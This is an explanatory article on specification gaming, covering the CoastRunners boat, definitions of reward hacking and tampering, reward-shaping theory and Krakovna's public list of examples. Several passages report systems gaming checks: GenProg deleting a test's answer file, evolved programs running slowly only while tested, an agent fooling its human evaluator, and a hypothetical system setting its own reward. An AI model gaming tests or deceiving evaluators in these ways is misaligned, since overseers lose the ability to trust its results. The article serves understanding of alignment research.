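# The CoastRunners boat and the lists of specification gaming examples: how alignment researchers share them and what each group concludes

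## What is specification gaming, and who argues about it?

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to steer its boat in circles around a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

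AI researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, where a system literally meets its stated objective but doesn't do what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). People who disagree about much else in AI have cited it since, and they agree about what the boat did but not about what it is an example of.

### Reinforcement learning

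The boat learned by reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. At each step, the program, called the agent, receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In a racing game, the state might be the picture on the screen and the actions the possible moves of the controls. The designers write a reward function, which sets how much reward each event brings. The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

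An action's effects may show up much later, so the training algorithm aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, one point at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, while a single prize of 200 points a hundred steps ahead counts for only about 73. The formula doesn't refer to races or winning them, and an algorithm that maximizes this sum well will push the policy towards the steady points.

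Reward is an input to training, and a trained policy can keep choosing actions without receiving any. So saying that an agent "maximises reward" can mean either that the algorithm shaped the policy towards high return or that the trained policy itself pursues reward as a goal. Part of the disagreement about the boat depends on which of these a writer means.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The objective designers specify differs from the one they intend. In CoastRunners, the intended objective was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The specified objective was the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect progress round the course. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. OpenAI said designers use "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is difficult to capture exactly what they want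 an agent to do.

Standard advice is to avoid proxies where possible. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and never for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, uses the 1987 dungeon game NetHack to show why this advice is hard to follow. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that one rewarded only for winning would get no signal to learn from. Designers therefore commonly use the game's score as a proxy, but the score also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. Designers also use proxies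 for goals that are met often enough but are too hard to write down, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation.

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law applies to people as well as programs. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) opens with the boat, then gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

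Goodhart's law covers several different failures. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical text about agents that are part of the world they reason about, borrows a division into four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: strong optimisation pushes into a range of cases where the old correlation no longer holds.
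- Causal: the proxy and the goal move together, but raising the proxy does nothing to bring about the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy.

The boat looks most like the extremal case. People who play CoastRunners as a race presumably score higher when they race well, so the researchers' assumption was reasonable for human players. Circling endlessly in a lagoon is far outside what those players do.

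### Specification gaming, reward hacking, reward tampering

The usual definition comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It defines the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its first example is a robot arm that was meant to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

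"Specification" here includes the reward function, the training environment, and the designers' assumptions about that environment. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming because the designers had wrongly assumed that the physics was sound.

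Whether a solution counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended, so some cases are hard to classify. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that expert players had not foreseen. People admired this unexpected way of satisfying the stated objective because winning was what the designers wanted. The DeepMind researchers place Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The intention is obvious for a boat race, but two designers might disagree about it for a task such as giving good advice.

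Reward hacking means getting high reward in ways the designer did not want. Many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, use it as a synonym for specification gaming. Others are less consistent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for example, equates the two terms and then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. A newer usage separates them by when the exploit appears. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, uses "reward hacking" for exploits a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for exploits that appear once the model is deployed. It adds that reward hacking may often lead to specification gaming. Under this usage, the boat's behavior is reward hacking, because it learned to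 circle during training.

There is also a mathematical definition, due to Skalse and colleagues. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward function and $J_T(\pi)$ for its expected return under the true one. The proxy is unhackable if, for every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ under consideration,

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \;\Rightarrow\; J_T(\pi') \geq J_T(\pi).$$

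*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy reward unhackable if a gain on the proxy never means a loss on the true reward. One counterexample is enough to make a proxy hackable. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon earns more points than completing the course but is worse as a race. The definition refers only to two reward functions and a set of policies, not to what any agent knows or wants, so the CoastRunners score was hackable before OpenAI trained anything on it.

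Reward tampering is a narrower category, in which an agent gets reward by interfering with how the reward is computed or stored. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification exists somewhere physically, as a function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to alter it. Their example is a traffic system that satisfies its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which changes what they ask for. In a more extreme case, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The CoastRunners boat exploited a badly chosen objective without interfering with the scoring.

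### Exemplars

The DeepMind post, the paper by Skalse and colleagues and the 2026 collection of anecdotes all use the boat to explain specification gaming. In philosophy of science, a concrete case that teaches members of a field what their problems look like is called an exemplar. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists learn their trade mainly from shared examples, which he called paradigms, and much less from explicit rules. He used "paradigm" loosely (one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses), and in a 1969 postscript he split it into two senses. The first was the whole stock of beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. The second was "the concrete problem-solutions that students encounter from the start of their scientific education", which he renamed exemplars. Physicists, for example, begin with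 the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets.

On this account, students learn from exemplars to see a new situation as like an old one. Kuhn describes students who understand a chapter perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end until they see that one of them resembles a problem they have already solved. Research has advanced the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli then found a way to treat water flowing from an opening like Huygens's pendulum. All three problems fall under one law, but a newcomer would have learned very little from the law alone.

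An argument Thomas Kuhn made in 1962 bears directly on the boat. Scientists can agree that Newton or Lavoisier solved a group of problems and still disagree, sometimes without knowing it, about which features of the solution made it last. They can, he wrote, "agree in their identification of a paradigm without agreeing on" its interpretation. He also describes an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum.

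The boat is an odd exemplar, though, because Kuhn's examples are solved problems and the boat is a failure. A student who has worked through the pendulum can go on to solve other problems, but nobody learns from the boat how to write a good reward function. A researcher who knows the boat will, however, recognize the same pattern in the NetHack agents that kill monsters near the top of the dungeon. The lack of a solution probably also leaves more room for disagreement. Two physicists who disagree about why Newton's mechanics works still have to get the same period for the same pendulum, but researchers who interpret the boat differently have no such calculation in common.

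### Four camps

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The people who argue about the CoastRunners boat fall into four rough groups. The groups overlap, and researchers move between them.

Safety researchers who work on reward design blame the specification. They include Victoria Krakovna, who has kept a public list of such cases since 2018, and her DeepMind co-authors Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Shane Legg. They also include Amodei and Clark, who wrote the OpenAI post. The DeepMind group attributes specification gaming to the misspecified task and explicitly rules out a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that a better algorithm makes the problem worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

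Theorists who reason about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, see the boat as a small instance of what strong optimisation does to any imperfect goal. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best known, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency*, work in the same tradition. These theorists worry particularly about extremal failures, because the behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful and is therefore hard to foresee.

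Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who developed an approach called shard theory, argue that reward reinforces whatever computation produced the rewarded action, but that this does not in itself make reward the trained system's goal. On this reading, training strengthened the CoastRunners boat's habit of circling, and it would be a mistake to think the boat wanted points.

Sceptics see specification gaming as an ordinary engineering fault, in which someone chose a poor score and can replace it with a better one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, hold a similar view. The anecdotes give it some support. The developer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. When he raised the threshold for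 what counted as new, the agent explored further. Even OpenAI, in its post about the boat, wrote that the behaviour "contravenes the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable".

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that grades experiments by the soundness of their methods, rates a 2025 finding of specification gaming in reasoning models as only "weakly plausible". It cites questionable prompts that varied too little and a loose definition of the behaviour being tested.

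## What did the CoastRunners boat do, and why?

### The experiment

On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let a learning program operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The release included 1,000 Flash games, which were small browser games, and 100 of them had reward functions. With Atari games, researchers could read signs of success from the game's memory, but each Flash game stored that information in its own way. Many of the Flash games showed a score on screen, so the engineers trained a neural network to read it and send it to the learning program as its reward. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), reinforcement learning worked on several racing games after some standard tricks, such as rescaling the rewards.

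Sixteen days later, Amodei and Clark described a racing game where it had worked too well. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of its learning systems' performance on racing games. CoastRunners was a Flash game, so the agent's reward was presumably the score shown on the screen. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) mistakenly describes CoastRunners as an Atari game.

OpenAI's agent circled in a lagoon with three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

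OpenAI also made the stronger claim that the agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. If so, the result doesn't depend on how good the human players were. The 20 percent figure does depend on their skill, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether they were trying to win the race or to collect points. Reaction time may matter too, though it is unclear whether it affected the CoastRunners comparison. When people played Pong through Universe, the game ran so fast that they scored only −11 on a scale from −21 to 21, while OpenAI's starter agent reached +17.

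OpenAI's account leaves out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the experiment. OpenAI did not name the learning algorithm, publish the code, or report the number of training runs, the training time, the episode length or the scores in points. Readers can't tell whether every run ended in the lagoon or only the one the researchers filmed. Nobody seems to have published a replication in CoastRunners itself. The closest thing is a much simpler imitation that DeepMind built in 2017.

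The boat is a single example, so it is weak evidence about how often such things happen. It is enough to support OpenAI's claim that a reasonable-looking score can be maximized by behavior its designers didn't anticipate, and that an ordinary learning algorithm can find that behavior.

### Why circling pays

The real scores are missing, so this example uses invented numbers. A boat that completes the course scores 200 points in total, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets worth 10 points each every six seconds. After seven circles, or 42 seconds, the circling boat has 210 points, more than the racing boat will ever score. If an episode (one attempt, from the start until the game resets) lasts 300 seconds, the circling boat completes 50 circles and scores 1,500 points.

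The obvious repair is a bonus for finishing. With a bonus of $B$ points the racing boat earns $200 + B$, so racing wins only if

$$200 + B > 1500, \quad \text{that is,} \quad B > 1300.$$

That threshold holds only for a 300-second episode. If the designers double the length, the loop earns 3,000 points and the bonus has to exceed 2,800. With no time limit and no discounting, no finite bonus is large enough.

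Discounting makes the right bonus harder to work out. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second and the loop's points spread evenly at five a second, 300 seconds of looping is worth about 475 points. If the racing boat gets all its points at the finish line and crosses it after 60 seconds, a bonus of roughly 660 is enough. If it needs 200 seconds, the bonus has to be roughly 3,300, because discounting removes most of the value of a prize that far away. So the designer would have to know the discount factor, which is a setting of the learning algorithm, and how fast the trained boat will be, which nobody knows before training.

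The real gap was probably much smaller than the one between 1,500 and 200. If the human players mostly finished the course, and their episodes were as long as the agent's, a finishing bonus of a little over a fifth of their average score would have made their way of playing worth more than circling, at least without discounting.

Even a generous bonus for finishing only helps an agent that has finished a race at least once during training. In the standard method, as OpenAI described it in the Universe release, agents start from scratch and "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials", learning to repeat whatever happens to bring reward. A boat that steers at random will hit a target long before it completes a course, and it can then gradually get better at hitting a cluster of targets that keep coming back. This is a guess about what happened, because OpenAI didn't say at what stage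 of training the agent settled in the lagoon.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Reward shaping means giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a distant goal. The agent may then earn more reward by collecting the small rewards than by reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards avoid this problem.

Their answer starts from a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, its potential. In a race, the potential could be the distance the boat has covered along the course. Each time the agent moves from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the designer adds to the ordinary reward the amount

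$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Leaving discounting aside, the agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount by moving back.

Now add up these extra rewards over $T$ steps, discounting each as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything in the middle cancels. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as the steps go on, and what remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and on nothing the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and whichever policy was best before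 the designer added the extra rewards is still best. (Where episodes end, the designer gets the same result by giving the final state a potential of zero.)

Under this scheme, the boat earns the same extra reward for going in a loop as for sitting still. If it leaves a state $s$ and returns $n$ steps later, or stays in $s$ for those $n$ steps, its extra reward is $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is zero without discounting. If the potential rises by 30 as the boat crosses the lagoon, it falls by 30 as the boat returns to where it started.

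No choice of potential can make the CoastRunners targets fit this scheme. In the invented example, a boat that idles at the mouth of the lagoon for six seconds gets no points, and a boat that makes one circle gets 30. Both start in the same place, end in the same place and take the same time. Potential-based rewards depend only on those three things, so they would have to give both boats the same reward. The argument depends on the targets coming back. If they stayed down, the circling boat would end in a different state, with three targets gone, and the lagoon would yield only 30 points in total.

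Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't rule out that an added reward without this form (apart from simple rescaling of the original reward) will make a worse policy come out best. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to such rewards, and gave methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from subgoals. Such rewards aren't always harmful, though. If the invented episode lasts only 30 seconds and a boat can finish the course in that time, five circles earn 150 points and racing earns 200, so the same badly formed targets do no harm. *Policy Invariance* identifies the rewards that are safe in every environment, but more rewards can be safe in a particular one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to characterise all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies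 in a given task.

### Two accounts of the cause

Krakovna and colleagues use this theorem to explain the boat's behavior. In their account, the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Because that reward was not potential-based, the best policy changed from racing to going in circles.

OpenAI's account differs from the DeepMind post's. In OpenAI's account, the researchers used the game's own score, which its makers had written for human players, and did not add a reward for hitting targets. Where the two differ, OpenAI's version is the better evidence, because OpenAI ran the experiment and the DeepMind post cites it without reporting a new one.

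The two accounts point to different repairs. Shaping assumes a main reward, to which the designer adds hints. As far as OpenAI's description goes, the CoastRunners agent had no main reward, and finishing the race was only the researchers' intention. If somebody had followed the 1999 theorem and replaced the target rewards with potential-based ones, changing nothing else, every policy would have earned the same return, and the boat would have had no reason to prefer racing to anything else. The repair has to begin with a reward for racing, which potential-based hints can then make easier to learn from.

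In Universe, this first step would have taken the most work. The platform read scores off the screen because it had no general way to detect from inside a game whether the player had succeeded. Someone would have had to write a finish-line detector for CoastRunners, and presumably another for each racing game with the same fault.

DeepMind's account still works as an "as if" description. If one treats the race as the main reward and the targets as hints towards it, the theorem shows what is wrong with the hints. But this description leaves out the mistake OpenAI admitted to, which was trusting a borrowed measure without checking what would maximize it.

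### A boat race on a grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper by DeepMind researchers, had put the point about shaping more cautiously, describing the missing potential function as "one way to understand the issue". The paper rebuilt the CoastRunners problem as a simple boat race, one of a set of small test environments in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of cells.

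The track is a ring of eight cells around one block of wall. The middle cell on each side has an arrow that points clockwise. In the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, the agent loses 1 point every step and gains 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow. The episode ends after 100 steps. The designers also wrote a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees. It counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise moves, to represent what the designers want, which is for the agent to complete laps.

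An agent can cheat by stepping back and forth over one arrow cell. Each step onto the arrow earns a net 2 points and each step back loses 1, so 100 steps earn 50 points. Driving laps also earns 50 points, because every second cell on the track is an arrow. The code includes a hand-written demonstration of proper driving, which scores 50 on the visible reward and 100 on the hidden measure. The other figures follow from the rules.

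| Behaviour over 100 steps | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Drives clockwise laps | 50 | 100 |
| Steps back and forth over the first arrow | 50 | 0 |
| Goes on or turns back at random after each arrow | 50 | about 50 on average |

In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than racing, but on the miniature grid going back and forth only ties with driving laps. Both kinds of driver receive +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, so discounting can't separate them. On an arrow cell, going forward and going back both cost 1 point and lead to a corner, where the next move earns 2 points. An agent that has learned the visible reward perfectly therefore has no basis for choosing between them. If it settles on one fixed move for each of the four arrow cells, there are 16 possible combinations. It drives laps in only one of them and gets stuck going back and forth in the other 15. Real networks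 don't break ties evenly, so this count isn't a prediction, but it suggests that an agent could easily end up going back and forth on this grid even though doing so earns no extra reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the grid: A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from its latest experience, and Rainbow, which estimates how much each action is worth and also learns from stored experience. They trained each for a million steps with 20 different random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. They plot the boat race scores as curves, without giving figures in the text. Both algorithms reached high visible reward but scored badly on the hidden measure, because they "dither instead of completing the boat race".

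The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for guessing what a designer meant. They ask how an agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn the reward, and reply that they made the test unfair on purpose. Reward functions outside the laboratory will contain mistakes, and the researchers want agents that follow an objective in spirit and not to the letter. That is a reasonable defence of the environment as a test for future algorithms, but the environment is weaker as evidence about the lagoon because of the tie. Its code is open, so anyone can run it again, which nobody can do with the 2016 experiment.

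The grid also shows a limit of the shaping theorem. A lap ends in the cell where it began, so without discounting, any potential-based reward on the boat's position adds up to zero over a lap, just as it does for going back and forth. The hidden performance measure gives 8 points a lap, which no potential over positions can reproduce. The theorem shows how to add hints to a correct objective without changing which behavior is optimal, but not how to write that objective.

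### OpenAI's three remedies

Besides taking more care over reward functions, OpenAI proposed three lines of research that might prevent cases like the boat.

One remedy was learning from demonstrations, in which the agent imitates recordings of people and needs no reward function. Almost everyone would try to finish the course, so an imitator would too. Universe suited this approach because people and agents used the same interface and the platform could record human play. But the company usually trained an agent by imitation first and then switched to reinforcement learning on the given reward function. In CoastRunners, that second stage would have brought back the incentive to circle, although a boat that already raced competently might never have found the lagoon. Pure imitation avoids the problem, but an agent that only copies people is unlikely to outperform them.

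OpenAI also suggested human feedback, where a person judges the quality of whole episodes or even shares control with the agent. OpenAI thought a very small amount might have stopped this agent from going in circles. That seems right for the boat, since anyone who watches it for half a minute can see that it isn't racing. Human feedback is less reassuring for tasks where failure is harder to see, and Krakovna and colleagues later described an agent that learned to fool its human evaluator.

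The last was transfer learning. The agent would train on many similar games and infer from them a "common sense" reward function for a new one. Because the goal of most racing games is to finish, the inferred function would favor finishing in CoastRunners too and give less weight to the game's peculiar scoring. OpenAI considered this closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar game. Transfer learning was also close to the purpose of Universe, for which the company had just promised a transfer-learning benchmark.

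OpenAI warned that all these methods might have shortcomings, but it described only those of transfer learning. Transfer learning extrapolates a reward from earlier training, and the extrapolation can be wrong. An agent trained on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road matters little, then apply that lesson where the stakes are much higher. If a neural network does the extrapolating, adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a network give badly wrong answers, are a further risk. They could produce "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal, and an agent searching for reward might find them much as the boat found its lagoon. OpenAI did not report trying any of the three methods on CoastRunners.

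## Where did the lists of examples come from, and what is on them?

Stories like the boat's circulated for decades among researchers in digital evolution, who breed computer programs. A researcher starts with many variants of a program and scores each one with a fitness function, which is the equivalent of a reward function in reinforcement learning. The best scorers reproduce with small random changes, and after many generations the programs score very well. A researcher who wants a walking robot, for example, might score each design by how far it travels before it falls. As in CoastRunners, the score can rise for reasons the researcher never considered.

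### Stories that researchers told each other

Few of these stories were published, and Lehman, Clune and colleagues give two reasons in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Researchers usually see a program that defeats an experiment as a nuisance, so they fix the bug and move on. Surprise is also subjective, and scientific papers have no natural place for it. Researchers passed the stories on as jokes in talks and conversations, where details got lost.

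The paper's organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, so the accounts come from people who had worked on the experiments. They sorted the stories into four groups. In the first, researchers had written a fitness function that rewarded something other than what they wanted. In the second, evolution exploited a bug in the researchers' software or hardware. The other two groups, which have little to do with the boat, hold programs that did better than anyone expected and programs that reinvented something found in nature.

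Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. A loophole that takes one sentence to explain looks easy to foresee, which makes the experimenter look careless. They ask readers to give experimenters some leeway, since experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is fair, but people who have made a mistake also have a reason to remember it as unforeseeable, and the paper has no independent check on their accounts.

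### How Krakovna built the master list

By early 2018 several people were collecting examples. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had a list on his website, on the same page as his investigation of a famous story about a neural network and tanks. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, included some in a February 2018 blog post on why reinforcement learning is hard. The researcher Catherine Olsson had collected others.

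On 2 April 2018 Krakovna merged these collections and the evolution anecdotes into one public spreadsheet. In her announcement, which Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* reproduces, she described the master list as a resource for safety research and discussion and linked to a form where anyone can submit a case. She wanted entries that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", such as a robot that gets the top walking score without taking a step, rather than one that walks badly because it has had too little training. Krakovna checks the submissions herself and also leaves out solutions that are merely surprising. By the time the list had 50 entries, she estimated she had spent about ten hours on it.

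DeepMind (2022) set up a separate public spreadsheet for a related failure called goal misgeneralisation. In these cases, the designers reward only the behaviour they want, but the system learns a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. The master list is for cases where the fault lies in the task the designers set.

One saved copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has columns for each case's title, a one- or two-sentence description, a link to a video or picture, the authors, the original source and a credit for whoever pointed the case out. Krakovna later reworked the descriptions with help from Peter Vamplew, an AI researcher who had contributed an example about his own robot. In a later copy, each entry has a type of algorithm, an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. Filling in these fields requires stating what the designers wanted, which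 makes a weak case easier to spot.

The list began with 30 entries and doubled in its first two years, with 50 when Krakovna reviewed the project and about 60 in April 2020. It then grew more slowly. *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. The later copy, which a GitHub user posted under the mistaken title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, with sources up to 2023. Krakovna may have added more since.

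The later copy has nine entries that the earlier one lacks, and six of those concern programs that produce text. They include Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening a user, Meta's Galactica inventing scientific papers, and language models that tend to agree with the user's views. The other three are a walking robot that used only one leg, a search for drug-like molecules that produced unrealistic ones, and an image generator. Its trainers rewarded it for matching the prompt, and it wrote the words "five tigers" into the picture instead of drawing the animals.

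Many entries on the master list came from the earlier collections. Of the 62 entries in the earlier copy of the list, 14 are credited to Lehman and colleagues, 10 to Gwern, and two each to Irpan and Olsson (one of Olsson's is shared with Gwern). Most of the rest came from individual contributors, four of them anonymous.

### Six entries, step by step

The example of the arm that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it on a blue one comes from an experiment by Popov and colleagues. In Krakovna's earlier description, the arm earned its reward once the block's bottom face was above a certain height. Turning the block over lifts that face by the height of the block, which was evidently enough. A LessWrong commenter on *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* asked why the arm didn't put the red block upside down on the blue one, which would have raised the face further. A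 threshold would explain this, since extra height would earn nothing. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

In 2019, Code Bullet, a programmer who makes videos about AI, trained a simulated robot to walk fast, and it learned to hook its legs together. He measured its velocity in Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, where pushing one leg into the other produced forces that no real body would feel. A similar entry, from a 2013 experiment with soft robots, shows how such forces can arise. A simulator advances in small time steps, and a body can sink into the floor between one step and the next. The software then pushes it back out, which gives the body extra energy. Overlapping legs probably set off the same kind of correction.

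Tom Murphy's PlayFun program, described in 2013, chose button presses for Nintendo games, and he wanted it to play roughly as a person would. In Tetris, the pieces pile up until the player runs out of room and loses. PlayFun paused the game and left it paused, so it never lost. The later copy gives the misspecified goal as "maximize score", but a paused game earns no points. Pausing is better only if the program's objective counts a lost game as worse than a paused one.

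**The circling bicycle.** The boat had a forerunner in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal, but didn't penalise it for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in a stable loop around the goal. Suppose each metre of progress is worth one point and the loop takes the bicycle between 20 and 30 metres from the goal. Each lap then earns 10 points on the way in and loses none on the way out. Under the rule that Ng, Harada and Russell published a year later, the bicycle would lose the same 10 points on the way out, apart from discounting.

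GenProg, a tool that Westley Weimer described in 2013, repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and keeping the versions that do better on tests. One test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted that file and had the program output nothing, so the comparison found no difference. Another test checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Returning an empty list exploits a careless test, while deleting the file is closer to reward tampering because it damages the standard used for scoring.

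In an experiment with self-copying programs, a researcher wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. After each mutation, he moved the mutant into an isolated test environment, measured its speed, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Mutants that ran slowly under test conditions and quickly everywhere else survived, and their descendants took over. He then randomised the test inputs so that the programs couldn't detect the test. The programs evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some of the fast ones still passed. This required no awareness of the test, because deleting the mutants that tested as fast was enough to favour those that were slow only during testing.

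Other entries involve bugs in commercial games, such as Q\*bert, or errors by human judges, such as believing that a robot hand had grasped an object when it only seemed to. Ten of the 62 entries in the earlier copy date from before 2000. The oldest concern Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote to discover useful rules of thumb. It learned to list itself as the author of highly rated ideas that it had not produced.

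### How reliable are the entries?

Most entries lead back to a research paper, and many to a video, so a reader can usually check that the behaviour happened. A few have much weaker evidence. One, about a program that guessed the labels of images from where the files were stored on a hard drive, comes from a Hacker News forum comment on an article about how Microsoft ranked its employees. Another came from a tweet by way of a Tumblr blog. The person who tweeted it had rewarded a Roomba vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumpers, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

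The Roomba story is plausible. Vamplew's own contribution, from 2004, is a line-following robot that could only go forward, turn left or turn right. He rewarded it for staying on the path, and it learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns. But the Roomba is one of two entries missing from the later copy. Either Krakovna removed it or the person who copied the list left it out.

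It is often harder to tell whether an entry meets Krakovna's rule than whether the behaviour happened. Eurisko won a naval war game two years running, partly by spending its budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The later copy lists the intended goal as winning within the "spirit of the game", and the losing players may well have agreed, but Eurisko's fleets were legal and the purpose of the tournament was to win. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent found a way to make a key reappear, but according to a note in the earlier copy, this may have been a deliberate feature. In the space game Elite Dangerous, computer-controlled enemies attacked players with absurdly powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault merged the properties of different weapons. It is therefore doubtful that any program was optimising anything.

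The chatbot entries stretch the definition further. The later copy lists Bing's misspecified goal as "output the most likely next word". The threat gamed that objective only if threatening the user was a high-scoring continuation, and the entry gives no evidence that it was. The threat may have been an ordinary prediction error or the result of later training. The entry for Galactica's fake papers has the same problem. These entries have nothing like the boat's score, which anyone can compare with how it did in the race.

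Small changes in wording matter too. In the earlier copy, the Lego arm is rewarded for reaching a certain height, but in the later one the goal is to "maximize the height" of the bottom face. Flipping the block where it stands fully satisfies the first objective, but it is only an easy gain under the second, because holding the block in the air would score more. The later copy is third-hand and abridges many entries, so the error may not be Krakovna's. Summaries are still worth checking against the original.

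### The network that learned the weather

Gwern's own collection developed alongside a story with no traceable source. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classifies every picture correctly, including ones it has never seen, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is about biased data rather than a badly chosen reward, but writers have used it to make a similar point. Yudkowsky told it in 2008, adding that it "might or might not be fact".

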